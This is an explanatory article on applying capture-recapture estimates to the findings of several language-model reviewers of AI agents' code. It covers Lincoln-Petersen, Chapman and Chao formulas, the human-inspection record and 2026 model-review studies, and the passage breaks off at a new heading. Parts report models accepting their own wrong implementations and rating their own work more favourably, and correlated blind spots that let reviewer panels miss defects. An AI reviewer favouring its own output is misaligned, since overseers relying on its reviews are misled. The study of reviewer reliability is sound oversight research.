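# Using several language-model reviewers to estimate what an AI agent's work still lacks or gets wrong

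## How the overlap between reviewers estimates what all of them missed

Capture-recapture is a statistical method for estimating the size of a population that nobody can count in full. Biologists developed it for wild animals. They trap some, mark them, release them, trap again some days later, and estimate the total from the share of the second catch that is already marked. Since 1992 software engineers have applied the same arithmetic to inspections, in which several people separately read a design document or a piece of code and list the defects they find. The more their lists overlap, the larger the share of all the defects they have probably found.

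The same question now comes up for work done by an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task of many steps on its own, for instance by searching the web, editing files and running programs. Suppose an agent changes an accounting program, and the user asks two other language models to each list everything wrong with the change. The first model lists ten defects, including a rounding error and a missing test that was required. The second lists eight. Five defects appear on both lists, so the user now knows of thirteen and wants to estimate how many more there are.

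A language model that does this job is called a model reviewer. A model that returns only a verdict or a score is called a "judge", and it leaves no list to compare. A defect is anything wrong with the work. The unwritten test is a defect of omission, meaning that something the task required is absent. The user wants to know the number of joint misses, which are the defects that no reviewer reported. Capture-recapture estimates three for this example. The calculation is short, but it depends on conditions that human inspectors don't fully meet and that language models may meet even less well.

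### From trapped animals to listed defects

The translation from wildlife to review goes term by term:

| Counting animals | Reviewing an agent's work |
|---|---|
| Animal | Defect |
| Trapping occasion | One reviewer's pass over the work (a capture occasion) |
| Mark | The defect's entry on the first reviewer's list |
| Recapture | The second reviewer's report of the same defect |
| Animal that escapes every trap | Joint miss |

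*Capture Recapture* (Fewster, 2015) explains why records of the animals that were caught can be used to estimate how many were never caught. Animals caught at least once are still missed on some trapping attempts, and how often this happens gives the chance of capture on each attempt. That chance can then be used to estimate the number of animals that every attempt missed.

With two reviewers the calculation takes one line. Write N for the unknown total, n1 and n2 for the number of defects on each list, and m for the number on both. The second reviewer found m of the n1 defects on the first list, a success rate of m/n1. Its success rate on all the defects is n2/N. If the first list is a fair sample of the defects, the two rates should be about equal, and solving for N gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

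N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

For the accounting program that is 10 × 8 / 5 = 16, three more than the thirteen on the lists.

*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) derives the same formula from a two-by-two table of defect counts, where *a* is the number both reviewers found, *b* the number only the first found, *c* the number only the second found, and *d* the number neither found. Only *d* is unknown. If the reviewers are independent, meaning that one finding a defect does not change the chance that the other finds it, then the table's odds ratio, *ad/bc*, equals 1. So *d* = *bc/a*, which here is 5 × 3 / 5 = 3. The estimate therefore depends only on the number of shared finds and each reviewer's number of singletons, which are defects that exactly one reviewer reported.

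### Small counts and larger teams

A review usually turns up a dozen defects or so, where a wildlife survey may deal with hundreds of animals, and at that size the simple ratio is unstable. With no overlap it has a zero in the denominator. Chapman's small-sample form, from 1951, avoids this:

N ≈ (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

The estimate for the accounting example is now 15.5 instead of 16. For two lists of five and four defects with none in common, the estimate is 29. It is based on very little evidence, but it is finite, and it is correctly read as a sign that the reviewers have found only some of the defects.

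For three or more reviewers a common choice is a lower bound due to the statistician Anne Chao. Let t be the number of capture occasions, D the number of distinct defects on all the lists together, f1 the number of singletons and f2 the number of defects that exactly two reviewers found. The bound is

N ≥ D + ((t − 1)/t) × f1² / (2 × f2)

Suppose four reviewers report 30 distinct defects, of which 12 appear on only one list and 8 appear on exactly two. The second term, which estimates how many defects all four missed, is 3/4 × 144/16, or 6.75, so the work contains at least about 37 defects.

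The proof that this is a bound assumes that every reviewer finds a given defect with the same probability p, though p may differ between defects. All t reviewers miss the defect with probability (1 − p)^t. Exactly one finds it with probability t × p(1 − p)^(t−1), and exactly two with probability t(t − 1)/2 × p²(1 − p)^(t−2). Summing each expression over all the defects gives the expected number of joint misses, f0, and the expected f1 and f2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result on sums of products, then gives (f1/t)² ≤ f0 × 2f2/(t(t − 1)), which rearranges to the second term of the bound. The two sides are equal only when p is the same for every defect. If some defects are harder to find than others, the true number of misses is larger than the bound, but the counts don't show how much larger. Older versions leave out the factor (t − 1)/t, which makes little difference over ten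 nights of trapping but doubles the estimated misses with two reviewers.

Biologists also use the jackknife, which in its simplest form adds ((t − 1)/t) × f1 to D. With two reviewers, it therefore adds half the number of singletons, no matter how many defects both reviewers missed. The jackknife and Chao's bound allow for animals, or defects, that differ in how easy they are to catch, while Lincoln-Petersen and Chapman allow for reviewers who differ in skill.

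### Five assumptions

The two-reviewer formulas give the right total, apart from random scatter, if five things hold.

- The set of defects stays fixed. Both reviewers must read the same version of the work, so the agent cannot repair anything between the two passes.
- The reviewers are independent. Reviewers who compare notes will share more finds than chance would produce, and reviewers who divide the work between them will share fewer.
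- Every defect is equally catchable for a given reviewer. Strictly, a weaker condition will do: the defects that are hard for one reviewer must not tend to be hard for the other.
- Whoever compares the lists matches findings exactly. If two differently worded descriptions of one defect pass for two defects, m falls and the estimate rises.
- There are no false findings. An invented defect lengthens one list without adding to the overlap, which again pushes the estimate up.

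Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, see little difficulty in the first assumption, since inspectors normally read the same document. They think equal catchability needs the most attention. The last two assumptions caused little trouble in their experiment because they knew all the defects beforehand and two people went through the inspectors' lists to merge duplicates. A user checking an agent's new output has neither a list of known defects nor two people to merge duplicates.

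### What happens when reviewers miss the same things

Suppose a piece of work has 100 defects and two reviewers find 60 each. If they are independent, the second finds 60% of the first one's 60, so they have 36 in common and have found 84 between them. The estimated total is 60 × 60 / 36 = 100, which correctly implies that both missed 16.

If the two reviewers still find 60 of the 100 defects each, but 48 of their finds are the same, they have found 72 defects between them. The estimated total is then 60 × 60 / 48 = 75, which implies that 3 defects are left when 28 are. The result looks reassuring to the user because both reviewers found many defects and agreed on most of them.

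| Shared finds | Distinct defects found | Estimated total | Implied misses | Real misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 | 120 | 30 | 10 |
| 36 | 84 | 100 | 16 | 16 |
| 48 | 72 | 75 | 3 | 28 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The last two columns show that as the reviewers grow more alike, the pair misses more defects, but the estimated number of missed defects falls. In the bottom row, the reviewers' lists are identical, so the formula estimates that they missed no defects when they actually missed 40.

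The general result is simple. Let p1 and p2 be the chances that each reviewer finds a defect, and p12 the chance that both do. As the number of defects grows, n1 approaches N × p1, n2 approaches N × p2 and m approaches N × p12, so the estimate tends to

N × p1p2 / p12

In the example, 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.48 is 0.75, so the estimate is 75. A longer piece of work with more defects would not correct this error, because larger counts only reduce the scatter around the wrong number. Chapman's form does not correct it either, giving 74.9. The two reviewers' hits and misses have a correlation of 0.5 in this example, so measurements of how often different models make the same errors are directly relevant to the method.

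Positive dependence, the tendency of reviewers to find and miss the same defects, has two sources. One is blind spots that reviewers share. Two models trained on much the same text may both have outdated information about a function in a software library, and so miss a defect that a reviewer with current information would spot. The other is unequal catchability, meaning that some defects are harder than others for any reviewer to find. If the user's instructions mention a requirement only once, in a subordinate clause on page nine, almost any reviewer is likely to overlook that the agent skipped it.

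Suppose that 75 of the 100 defects are ordinary, and each reviewer independently finds each of them with probability 0.8. Neither reviewer can find the other 25. On average, each reviewer then finds 60 defects and 48 appear on both lists, which matches the figures above. The estimate of 75 is correct, but only for the defects these reviewers can find. They may miss the other 25 because the two models have the same gap in their knowledge, or because nothing in the delivered work reveals those defects to anyone. A different kind of reviewer could help only in the first case, and the counts can't show which case applies because both produce the same two lists.

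El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations show how much error unequal catchability causes by itself. They simulated pairs of inspectors reading a document with 30 defects, a thousand times for each of 48 combinations of inspector skill and defect difficulty. The simulated inspectors never influenced each other. In one group of runs, each inspector found an easy defect with probability 0.72 and a hard one with probability 0.08. Chapman's estimate had a median error of zero when all the defects were easy, −27% when ten of the thirty were hard, and −53% when twenty were hard. The limit formula gives −26% and −51% for the same two mixtures, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the spread in difficulty. When the probabilities were closer together, at 0.48 and 0.32, the error shrank to about −10%.

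Differences between the inspectors distorted the estimate much less. When all defects were equally easy to find, pairing an inspector who found 81% of them with one who found 9% still gave a median error of only −10%. A user can pair a strong model reviewer with a weak one without spoiling the estimate, as long as the weak one isn't simply finding the easiest part of what the strong one finds, which is a large assumption.

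A biased estimate can still lead to the right decision. Suppose a document has 30 defects, the inspectors found 20, and the estimated total is 24. The estimate is 20% too low, but a manager who orders a second inspection only when the first found less than 57% of the defects will still decide correctly, because 20 is more than 57% of either total. El-Emam and Laitenberger used 57% as their lower threshold because a literature review had reported it as the average for code inspections. On this test, Chapman's form usually did better than the common practice of never inspecting twice. It failed in the hardest case, where twenty of the thirty defects were hard to find. The two inspectors together found about 41% of the defects on average, so a second inspection was almost always needed, but the estimate indicated one in only about 2% of the runs.

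### The record with human inspectors

Software engineers used the idea in testing before they used it in inspections. Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, trace it to Mills, who in 1972 proposed planting artificial defects in a program and measuring what share of them a tester found. Planted defects tend to be easier to find than real ones, so this share tends to overstate the share of real defects found. In 1973 Basin replaced the planted defects with a second tester, treating the defects the first tester found like the marked animals in a capture-recapture study.

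Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs brought the method to inspections in 1992. Their inspectors read requirements and design documents separately before meeting to discuss them, and the researchers estimated the total number of defects from the overlap between the inspectors' findings. Nobody knew the true number, so the researchers asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors said yes. This is weak support, because an inspector's impression of a document comes from the defects he or she noticed, and a defect that everyone overlooked affects neither the impression nor the estimate.

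A proper test needs documents whose defects are known. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, 1995) partly met this need by using a text with 38 planted grammar and spelling errors. The estimates were too low, and the paper proposed a correction that sorts defects into classes by how many readers found them. One version of the correction still underestimated the total, and another overestimated it.

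Briand and colleagues then ran the test that remains the most useful standard for model reviewers. They used four requirements specifications, one for a cash machine, one for a parking garage, and two for NASA's satellite ground-support software. With revisions there were eight versions, each with 15 to 29 known defects. The defects were real mistakes, made by the original writers or exposed in later stages of development, that the experimenters had put back into the text. They included omissions as well as incorrect and ambiguous statements, so the documents are closer to an agent's report than a page of spelling errors would be. Six to eight software professionals from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, working alone, read each version. Briand and colleagues grouped the readers' lists into every possible team of two or more, computed the estimates for each team, and compared them with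 the true count.

The estimates were mostly too low. For teams of two, Lincoln-Petersen had a median error of −45%, so it would typically estimate 16 defects in a document that had 29. The jackknife did worse, at −52%, and the simplest model, which treats all inspectors and all defects as alike, did somewhat better, at −36%. With three inspectors, these methods had median errors between −28% and −34%. In teams this small, only two of Chao's estimators kept their median error within the 20% that the researchers had set as tolerable in practice, and the researchers ruled out both because their estimates were occasionally far too high. With four or more inspectors, the estimators that allow for easy and hard defects had median errors of 5% to 16%, and Briand and colleagues recommended the jackknife among them. They advised against using capture-recapture with fewer than four inspectors unless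 it has already worked well in the organisation concerned.

The median bias of −45% for pairs leaves out 27 of the 139 possible pairs. The reviewers in those pairs found no defect in common, and the Lincoln-Petersen formula divides by the number of shared defects, so its estimate would have been infinite. Counting these pairs would probably make the typical underestimate a bit smaller than 45%, but the method would still give no usable estimate for about one pair in five.

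Medians also don't show how much the estimates vary. Chao's estimators were closer to the true number on average than the jackknife, but with small teams they occasionally produced absurd values, in one case fifteen times the true number. Briand and colleagues tried to remove the bias by scaling each new estimate up by the typical error on other documents. Across all documents, this brought the median error close to zero. With two inspectors, however, it nearly quadrupled the jackknife's variance. It also helped little on single documents, because estimates that had been far too low stayed too low and those that had been roughly right became too high.

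Padberg's *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection* reused the NASA experiments and listed how many defects each full team found. Across the eight runs in which inspectors read without a prescribed technique, teams of six to eight professionals found 123 of 179 defects, and everyone on the team missed the other 31%. The share missed ranged from 12 of 18 on one NASA document to none of 15 on its revised version a year later. Padberg's main complaint about capture-recapture is that users can't tell which of its estimates are bad.

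One answer to that complaint is to report a range. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, note that most earlier research had offered single numbers, and investigate intervals instead. Such an interval accounts for chance variation in which defects the reviewers find. But if its formula wrongly assumes that reviewers find defects independently, the interval will be narrow and centered near 75 when the true total is 100. The more defects there are, the narrower it will be relative to the estimate.

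Estimates from only two reviewers may be unreliable. In *Defect content estimation for two reviewers*, Wohlin, Petersson and colleagues (2001) note that reliable estimates become difficult or even impossible with few reviewers. They saw more promise in methods that also use records of earlier inspections, but a user who has just started giving work to an agent has no such records. Short documents are also a problem because they may contain too few defects. In *The Effect of the Number of Defects on Estimates*, Walia and Carver (2008) found a minimum of between 10 and 23 defects, depending on the estimator, and many of an agent's code changes will have fewer.

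The choice of estimator remains unsettled. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, found that most evaluations favoured the jackknife, though there was still little experience of using any of these methods in ordinary projects. Walia, Carver and Nagappan (2008), in *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates*, used data from 73 inspectors, far more than any earlier study, and preferred sample-coverage estimators. These use the proportion of singletons to estimate how much of the total chance of detection belongs to defects already on the lists. *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors*, a study from North Dakota State University, also ranks these estimators first and reports that they need the fewest inspectors.

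The estimate can also be too high. In an experiment on C programs, Runeson and Wohlin (1998) found that the standard estimator consistently gave too high a number, apparently because the inspectors had already found nearly all the defects. For *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, Walia and Carver (2008) had requirements documents from a student project inspected twice. The documents contained mistakes the students had actually made. The estimates were too low after the first inspection and too high after the second. Briand and colleagues argue that a low estimate is worse, because inspectors stop searching while defects remain, whereas a high estimate wastes at most another round of reading.

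## Models from five companies reviewing one team's code

The obvious way to look for independent model reviewers is to use models from different companies. *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) analysed the records of a software team that did this from April to early June 2026. The team gave each piece of code to two, three or four models, none of which saw the others' reports, and then worked out which findings were real. Anthropic's Claude had written some of the code. Stone, an independent researcher, studied how much a single model misses and made no capture-recapture estimate, but the published counts are detailed enough to make one.

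### What the models found

The data cover 18 "artifacts", Stone's word for a piece of work under review, here either code alone or code with design documents. Seventeen of them contain 154 confirmed defects in total. The other had no defects, and both its reviewers correctly passed it. Every reviewer followed the same 176-line template, which required a file and line number for each finding. A second prompt then asked the model to criticize its own report and revise it. The team kept only the revised version, so one capture occasion in this study is a fairly careful review.

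A Claude model drafted the answer key for each artifact from the reviewers' reports, and a maintainer of the code checked it. The maintainer compared only the most important claims with the source code, and many of the records of which model found what rely on extraction by AI agents. Claude models were also among the reviewers, so the key could be biased for or against them. Partly for this reason, Stone ranks only one model, Gemini 3.1, which was clearly the weakest.

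| Model | Company | Defects present | Found | Recall | 95% interval | Singletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 28 | 18 | 64.3% | 46–79% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 36 | 22 | 61.1% | 45–75% | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 111 | 66 | 59.5% | 50–68% | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | 43–72% | 15 |
| Qwen3.7-max | Alibaba | 88 | 45 | 51.1% | 41–61% | 9 |
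| Kimi k2.6 | Moonshot | 100 | 47 | 47.0% | 38–57% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 64 | 30 | 46.9% | 35–59% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 | Google | 39 | 6 | 15.4% | 7–30% | 4 |

"Defects present" counts only the confirmed defects in the artifacts the model reviewed. No artifact went to all eight versions, so the rows cover different sets of defects, and the highest recall comes from the smallest set.

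Newer models have since come out, including Claude Opus 5 in July, Opus 5.5 in September, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, all of which Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. Recall has also risen. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave review agents 1,000 code changes, each with a known bug that human developers had reported and fixed. Opus 4.6 caught 47.7% of the bugs in its five top-ranked comments, and Opus 5 caught 71.9%. Stone's recall figures are therefore probably too low for current models. Higher recall doesn't establish whether the newer models' findings overlap more or less than the older ones' did.

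Of the 154 defects, 87 were found by only one model each, 43 by two, 10 by three, and 14 by four. Each company's models reported some defects that no other company's models did, including four from Google's.

Stone also calculated how much of the answer key the models from a given number of companies would cover, averaging over every combination of companies. The coverage is 33.6% for one company, 57.1% for two, 74.6% for three, 88.7% for four and 100% for five. The gain from each additional company shrinks, from 23.5 percentage points for the second to 11.3 for the fifth.

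The curve starts misleadingly low because it treats a company as having missed every defect in artifacts that its models never received. Kimi found 47% of the defects in the code it reviewed, but the curve uses its share of all 154 defects, which is only 30.5%. GPT-5.5 and Qwen can be compared directly on the ten artifacts that Stone added to an earlier set of eight. Subtracting the earlier counts from the later ones shows that both models reviewed the code containing all 88 of the newer defects. GPT-5.5 found 52 of them (59%), Qwen found 45 (51%), and together they found 67 (76%). One company's model therefore finds more than half of these defects, and adding the second still raises the total by about 20 points.

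Coverage ends at 100% by construction, as Stone acknowledges, because the answer key consists almost entirely of what the models found. Coverage can be much lower when the key comes from elsewhere. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), the test cases included faulty programs that had already passed their visible tests. Twenty readings pooled across three model families caught 48.2% of these faulty programs, but also flagged 36% of the correct ones.

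### Estimating what all the reviewers missed

None of the estimates in this part are Stone's. They come from applying the formulas for human inspectors to the published counts.

Chao's lower bound depends partly on the number of reviewers, t, which varied between artifacts. With t = 2, the bound is 1/2 × 87² / (2 × 43), or 44 joint misses. With t = 4, it is 66. The total would then be at least 198 defects with t = 2 or 220 with t = 4, so the models found at most 78% or 70% of them, respectively. The "defects present" column adds up to 509, so an average of 3.3 models reviewed the code containing each confirmed defect. Using that average as t gives a pooled bound close to 60 joint misses.

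Single reviews caught a known defect in 259 of 509 chances, or 51%. Counting the missing defects would lower average recall to between 36% and 40%, if they were spread over the artifacts in the same way as the known ones.

These estimates are rough because they pool artifacts that had different numbers of reviewers. A defect that two out of two models find was probably easy to find, but when only two out of four find it, half the reviewers missed it. The pooled count of 43 includes both cases, so no single value of t is right for it.

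Because the formula squares the number of singletons, pooling artifacts can also lower the bound when reviewers agree much more on some artifacts than on others. Suppose two reviewers examine each of two artifacts. The first has two singletons and eight shared defects, and the second has eight singletons and two shared defects. Chao's bound gives 0.1 joint misses for the first and 8 for the second, about 8 in all. Pooling the counts gives ten singletons and ten shared defects, and the bound falls to 2.5. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that proves Chao's bound, the separate bounds for Stone's artifacts must add up to at least 44, and could add up to more than 66.

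The calculation should therefore be done separately for each artifact, which is also what a user needs when deciding whether to accept a particular change. Stone's paper gives only pooled counts, so nobody else can do this yet. Even with separate counts, the method might not work well, because the 17 artifacts with defects average nine confirmed defects each, which is below the minimum that Walia and Carver found for human inspectors.

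The estimate is also sensitive to small errors in the answer key. Stone found and fixed one case in which the records gave a model family too little credit. If five of the 87 singletons had in fact each been found by two models, the estimated range would drop from 44–66 to 35–53.

The two-reviewer formula avoids the problem of varying t. The next table gives its results for every pair of models whose overlap Stone reports. Overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of defects both models found divided by the number of distinct defects that at least one of them found.

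| Pair | Shared finds | Distinct defects found | Overlap | Lincoln-Petersen estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 and Qwen | 11 | 22 | 0.50 | 22–25 |
| GPT-5.5 and Qwen | 30 | 67 | 0.45 | 67–78 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 9 | 21 | 0.43 | 21–25 |
| Kimi and Opus 4.7 | 15 | 38 | 0.39 | 38–47 |
| Opus 4.7 and Qwen | 9 | 24 | 0.38 | 24–30 |
| Kimi and Opus 4.8 | 9 | 24 | 0.38 | 24–30 |
| GPT-5.5 and Kimi | 27 | 76 | 0.36 | 76–98 |
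| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | 17 | 48 | 0.35 | 48–62 |
| Kimi and Qwen | 18 | 56 | 0.32 | 56–76 |
| GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 | 10 | 34 | 0.29 | 34–48 |
| Gemini and Opus 4.6 | 0 | 20 | 0.00 | none |
| Gemini and GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 0.00 | none |

The estimates are ranges because Stone doesn't say how many of the unshared findings came from each model. The estimate is lowest if they all came from one model and highest if they were split evenly. For GPT-5.5 and Qwen, the reconstructed counts of 52 and 45 give an estimate of 78, the top of the range.

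In each of the two Gemini pairs, the models found no defect in common, so there is no finite estimate. Chapman's form isn't much help here. For Gemini and GPT-5.4 it gives between 103 and 160 defects, although the whole panel found at most 39. Gemini reported so few real defects that an overlap of zero is weak evidence of how many remain.

### Why low overlap does not show independence

The median overlap in the table is about 0.37, so a typical pair agreed on little more than a third of what the two models found. Stone interprets this as what one would expect if the models' errors were uncorrelated, with each company's models having different blind spots. If the errors were uncorrelated, the two-reviewer estimates would need no correction for shared blind spots, but the overlap can't establish that they were.

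Suppose two models list 50 defects each and share 27, an overlap of 27 out of 73 distinct defects, or 0.37. If the work has 93 defects, independent reviewers would be expected to share about 27 (50 × 50 / 93), as these two do. If the work has 200 defects, independent reviewers would be expected to share only 12 or 13. The overlap therefore can't show whether the models are independent unless the user knows how many defects both missed, which is what the user is trying to estimate.

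Stone's answer key is nearly the union of the models' findings, and Stone says that "defects missed by every model are not in it", so it can't show how many such defects there are. In an artifact with two reviewers, a defect that one model missed is in the key only because the other found it. Stone's conclusion that different model families miss largely different defects therefore partly results from how the key was made. Yang and colleagues raise the same objection to another benchmark, which adds model-written comments to its key and so can't measure performance on bugs that models fail to find.

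Their own key comes from bugs that developers pointed out in review or fixed later. Four of the model versions in Stone's study were also tested against this key, and their recall was 4 to 13 points lower than in that study. The comparison is rough because the code and scoring differed, but recall would differ in this direction if Stone's key left out bugs that all the models missed.

Stone's data allow a partial check, because a third or fourth model sometimes found a defect that a given pair had missed. The counts can be reconstructed for the pair Kimi and Qwen, as well as for GPT-5.5 and Qwen. Kimi and Qwen both reviewed the code containing 77 of the newer defects, of which Kimi found 38 and Qwen found 36.

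| Pair | Confirmed defects | Found by the pair | Joint misses implied by the estimate | Joint misses other models exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Qwen | 88 | 67 | 11 | 21 |
| Kimi and Qwen | 77 | 56 | 20 | 21 |

For GPT-5.5 and Qwen, the estimate is too low by ten defects, plus any that the whole panel missed. Chance could explain this: if the code had exactly 88 defects, two independent reviewers with these recalls would find 30 or more of the same defects about one time in ten. For Kimi and Qwen, the two numbers almost match, which would suggest independence if the other models found every defect this pair missed. Any defect that the whole panel missed would be another joint miss not included in the estimate.

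There were probably further defects. Stone reports that several models, even over several rounds of review, missed severe defects that later checks caught, and that some defects reached production. The reviewers sometimes verified the logic and data types of a change without checking the actual names in the database. Stone doesn't count the missed defects, so they can't confirm or refute the estimate of 44 to 66, but they do show that the team's panels missed some defects entirely.

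*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) does have a count of the errors that both reviewers missed, because the errors were planted. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. In one round of reviews, a fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They found 35 of the same errors, an overlap of 0.41, much like Stone's pairs. Independent reviewers would have shared about 24. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is 56 × 64 / 35, or 102, which implies that both reviewers missed 17 errors, when the actual number was 65.

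Song planted five types of errors, and some were much harder to find than others. On average, Claude found 48% of the factual errors but only 13% of the failures to handle context, while GPT-5.4 found 58% and 26%. These differences in difficulty would by themselves produce some of the excess overlap. The counts are also uncertain, because a program matched findings to errors by line number and keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The keywords were in Korean, but Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English. These weaknesses could change the size of the gap, but the example still shows that an estimate can be far below the true number of errors when the overlap is about 0.4.

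Low overlap also doesn't show that the reviews differ because the models come from different companies. A model that reviews the same code twice will usually report somewhat different defects each time. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes two model families that each found defects the other missed in the same code change, and notes that without a second run of one family, nobody can tell how much of the difference is run-to-run variation. Stone's team never repeated a review on unchanged code, so its records can't show this either, although Stone recommends using models from different companies over repeated passes by one model. Yang and colleagues had an agent merge three reviews into one. The merged review caught about one percentage point fewer bugs when the three reviews came from different models than when they came from the same model.

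### Models reviewing code written by their own family

In several of Stone's artifacts, a Claude Opus model reviewed code that a Claude Opus model had written. The writing and reviewing happened in separate sessions, so the reviewer did not have the author's reasoning, and Stone counted these as independent reviews. Stone excluded the one review in which a model checked a fix from its own session. This distinction is sensible, because Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate their own work more favourably later in the same conversation than when they see it in a fresh one.

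Stone found no consistent effect when the reviewer and the code's author came from the same model family. On two artifacts, the Claude reviewer missed defects that another company's model caught. It also caught the defects that Stone considered the most consequential of those every other reviewer missed. Excluding same-family reviews removes six defects that no other reviewer found and raises the share of defects found by only one reviewer from 56.5% to 59.5%.

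A model reviewing its own code in a fresh session no longer has the author's notes, but it still has the same training. Cuadron and Gupta tested the effect of this on far more cases. They had ten models judge finished code from all ten, in fresh sessions and without naming the author. The test included 109 wrong implementations by each model, each paired with a correct one by the same model. The three OpenAI models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37% to 52% of those by other models. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. Four of the ten models showed no clear difference between judging their own code and judging others'.

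The OpenAI models also rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct implementations, compared with 45% to 61% of other models' correct implementations. They were more lenient towards their own code whether or not it was right. This may be because a model interprets an ambiguous request the same way when writing code and when reviewing it. The models returned only verdicts, not lists of problems, so the experiment can't be used to calculate how much their findings overlapped.

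A model sometimes reviews its own code better than a model from another family does. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested two of Stone's models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read a draft and returned a corrected program without running it. Of GPT-5.5's drafts, 71.6% were correct. Its own review raised that share to 84.5%, and Claude's raised it to 89.7%. Of Claude's drafts, 91.4% were correct. Its own review left that share unchanged, while GPT-5.5's lowered it to 82.8%, mainly by breaking programs that had worked.

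One lenient reviewer distorts a capture-recapture estimate less than two reviewers with the same blind spot. If Claude and GPT-5.5 both review code that Claude wrote, GPT-5.5 may still list a defect that Claude can't see in its own work. That defect counts as a singleton, which raises the estimate. If two Claude sessions review the code, neither lists that defect, and both list the defects that Claude finds easily. Song's data fit this pattern. Claude and GPT-5.4 gave an estimate of 102 errors when there were 150. Two Claude sessions found 64 errors between them and gave an estimate of 71 or 77, depending on which two runs Song paired.

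The mixed pair also found more errors, 85 of the 150. GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer may explain this more than mixing families does. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare them, two sessions of GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance.

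## Repeated runs and different prompts of one model in security review

A user who has only one model can still get several different lists of defects from it, because the model picks each word partly at random and so its reviews vary from one session to the next. The user can also vary the instructions, for instance by asking one session to look for security problems and another for accessibility problems. Both are easy ways to get more capture occasions, but identical runs tend to make the estimate too low, and specialised prompts can make it far too high.

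Most of the evidence comes from security review, where the defects are vulnerabilities, meaning mistakes that an attacker could exploit.

### Five identical scans

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's findings change from one run to the next. They work for Snyk, a security company whose product Snyk Code searches source code for vulnerabilities and returns the same list every time. They had five settings of Claude, each a model version at a given effort level, scan each of ten small JavaScript web applications five times with the same prompt, for a total of 250 scans. They also ran 50 scans with Snyk Code.

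The reference list consists of the 44 findings that Snyk Code itself reported. Tal and colleagues say that their product's score of 100% only means that it reproduced its own output. Snyk (2026) plans an independent reference list for a later release. Until then, a Claude finding outside the list may be false or may be a real vulnerability that Snyk Code missed. There is a likely example of each. In one application, all 25 Claude scans reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query, but the function in question only prints the query and never runs it. In another application, all 25 scans reported an SQL injection that is probably real, so agreement across repeated scans did not distinguish the false finding from the probably real one.

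Claude's findings outside the list add up to 161:

| Number of runs that reported the finding | Findings outside the list | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 80 | 49.7% |
| 2 of 5 | 24 | 14.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 23 | 14.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 12 | 7.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 22 | 13.7% |

Chao's lower bound uses only the first two rows. With five capture occasions, it adds 4/5 × 80²/(2 × 24), or 107, for a total of at least 268. If we take the counts at face value, more scans with the same settings would turn up at least 107 more findings of this sort, and an unknown share of them would be real.

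These figures are doubtful at face value, though. The tally counts a finding separately for each setting that reported it, so 161 overstates the number of different problems. It also identifies findings by line number, so if two runs place the same problem a few lines apart, the tally counts that problem as two singletons. This inflates the bound, which squares the number of singletons.

Findings that matched the list were much more stable. Of 158 such findings, again counted separately for each setting, 134 appeared in all five runs. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which matched findings to the list only by vulnerability type, not by file or line. A report that moved by a few lines between runs would count as the same finding if it matched the list, but as a new one if it didn't.

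The results for the separate settings are more informative than the totals:

| Claude setting | List findings matched (of 44) | Matched in all five runs | Findings outside the list | Singletons among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, medium effort | 25 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6, high effort | 26 | 25 | 6 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7, maximum effort | 35 | 26 | 36 | 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6, medium effort | 36 | 29 | 60 | 37 |
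| Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 36 | 29 | 54 | 25 |

Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced no singletons, on or off the list. Chao's bound and the jackknife therefore both give an estimate of zero missed defects, but it missed 19 of the 44 findings on the list. Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort had at least 37 singletons, which gives a jackknife estimate of about 30 missed defects, but it missed only 8 findings on the list. A user who chose the reviewer with the higher estimated completeness would pick the one that found less.

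Sonnet reported at least 11 of the 19 misses, so they are not just peculiarities of Snyk's product. For example, Opus 4.6 never reported a missing protection against forged requests, which Opus 4.7 and both Sonnet settings reported every time.

### What a repeated run measures

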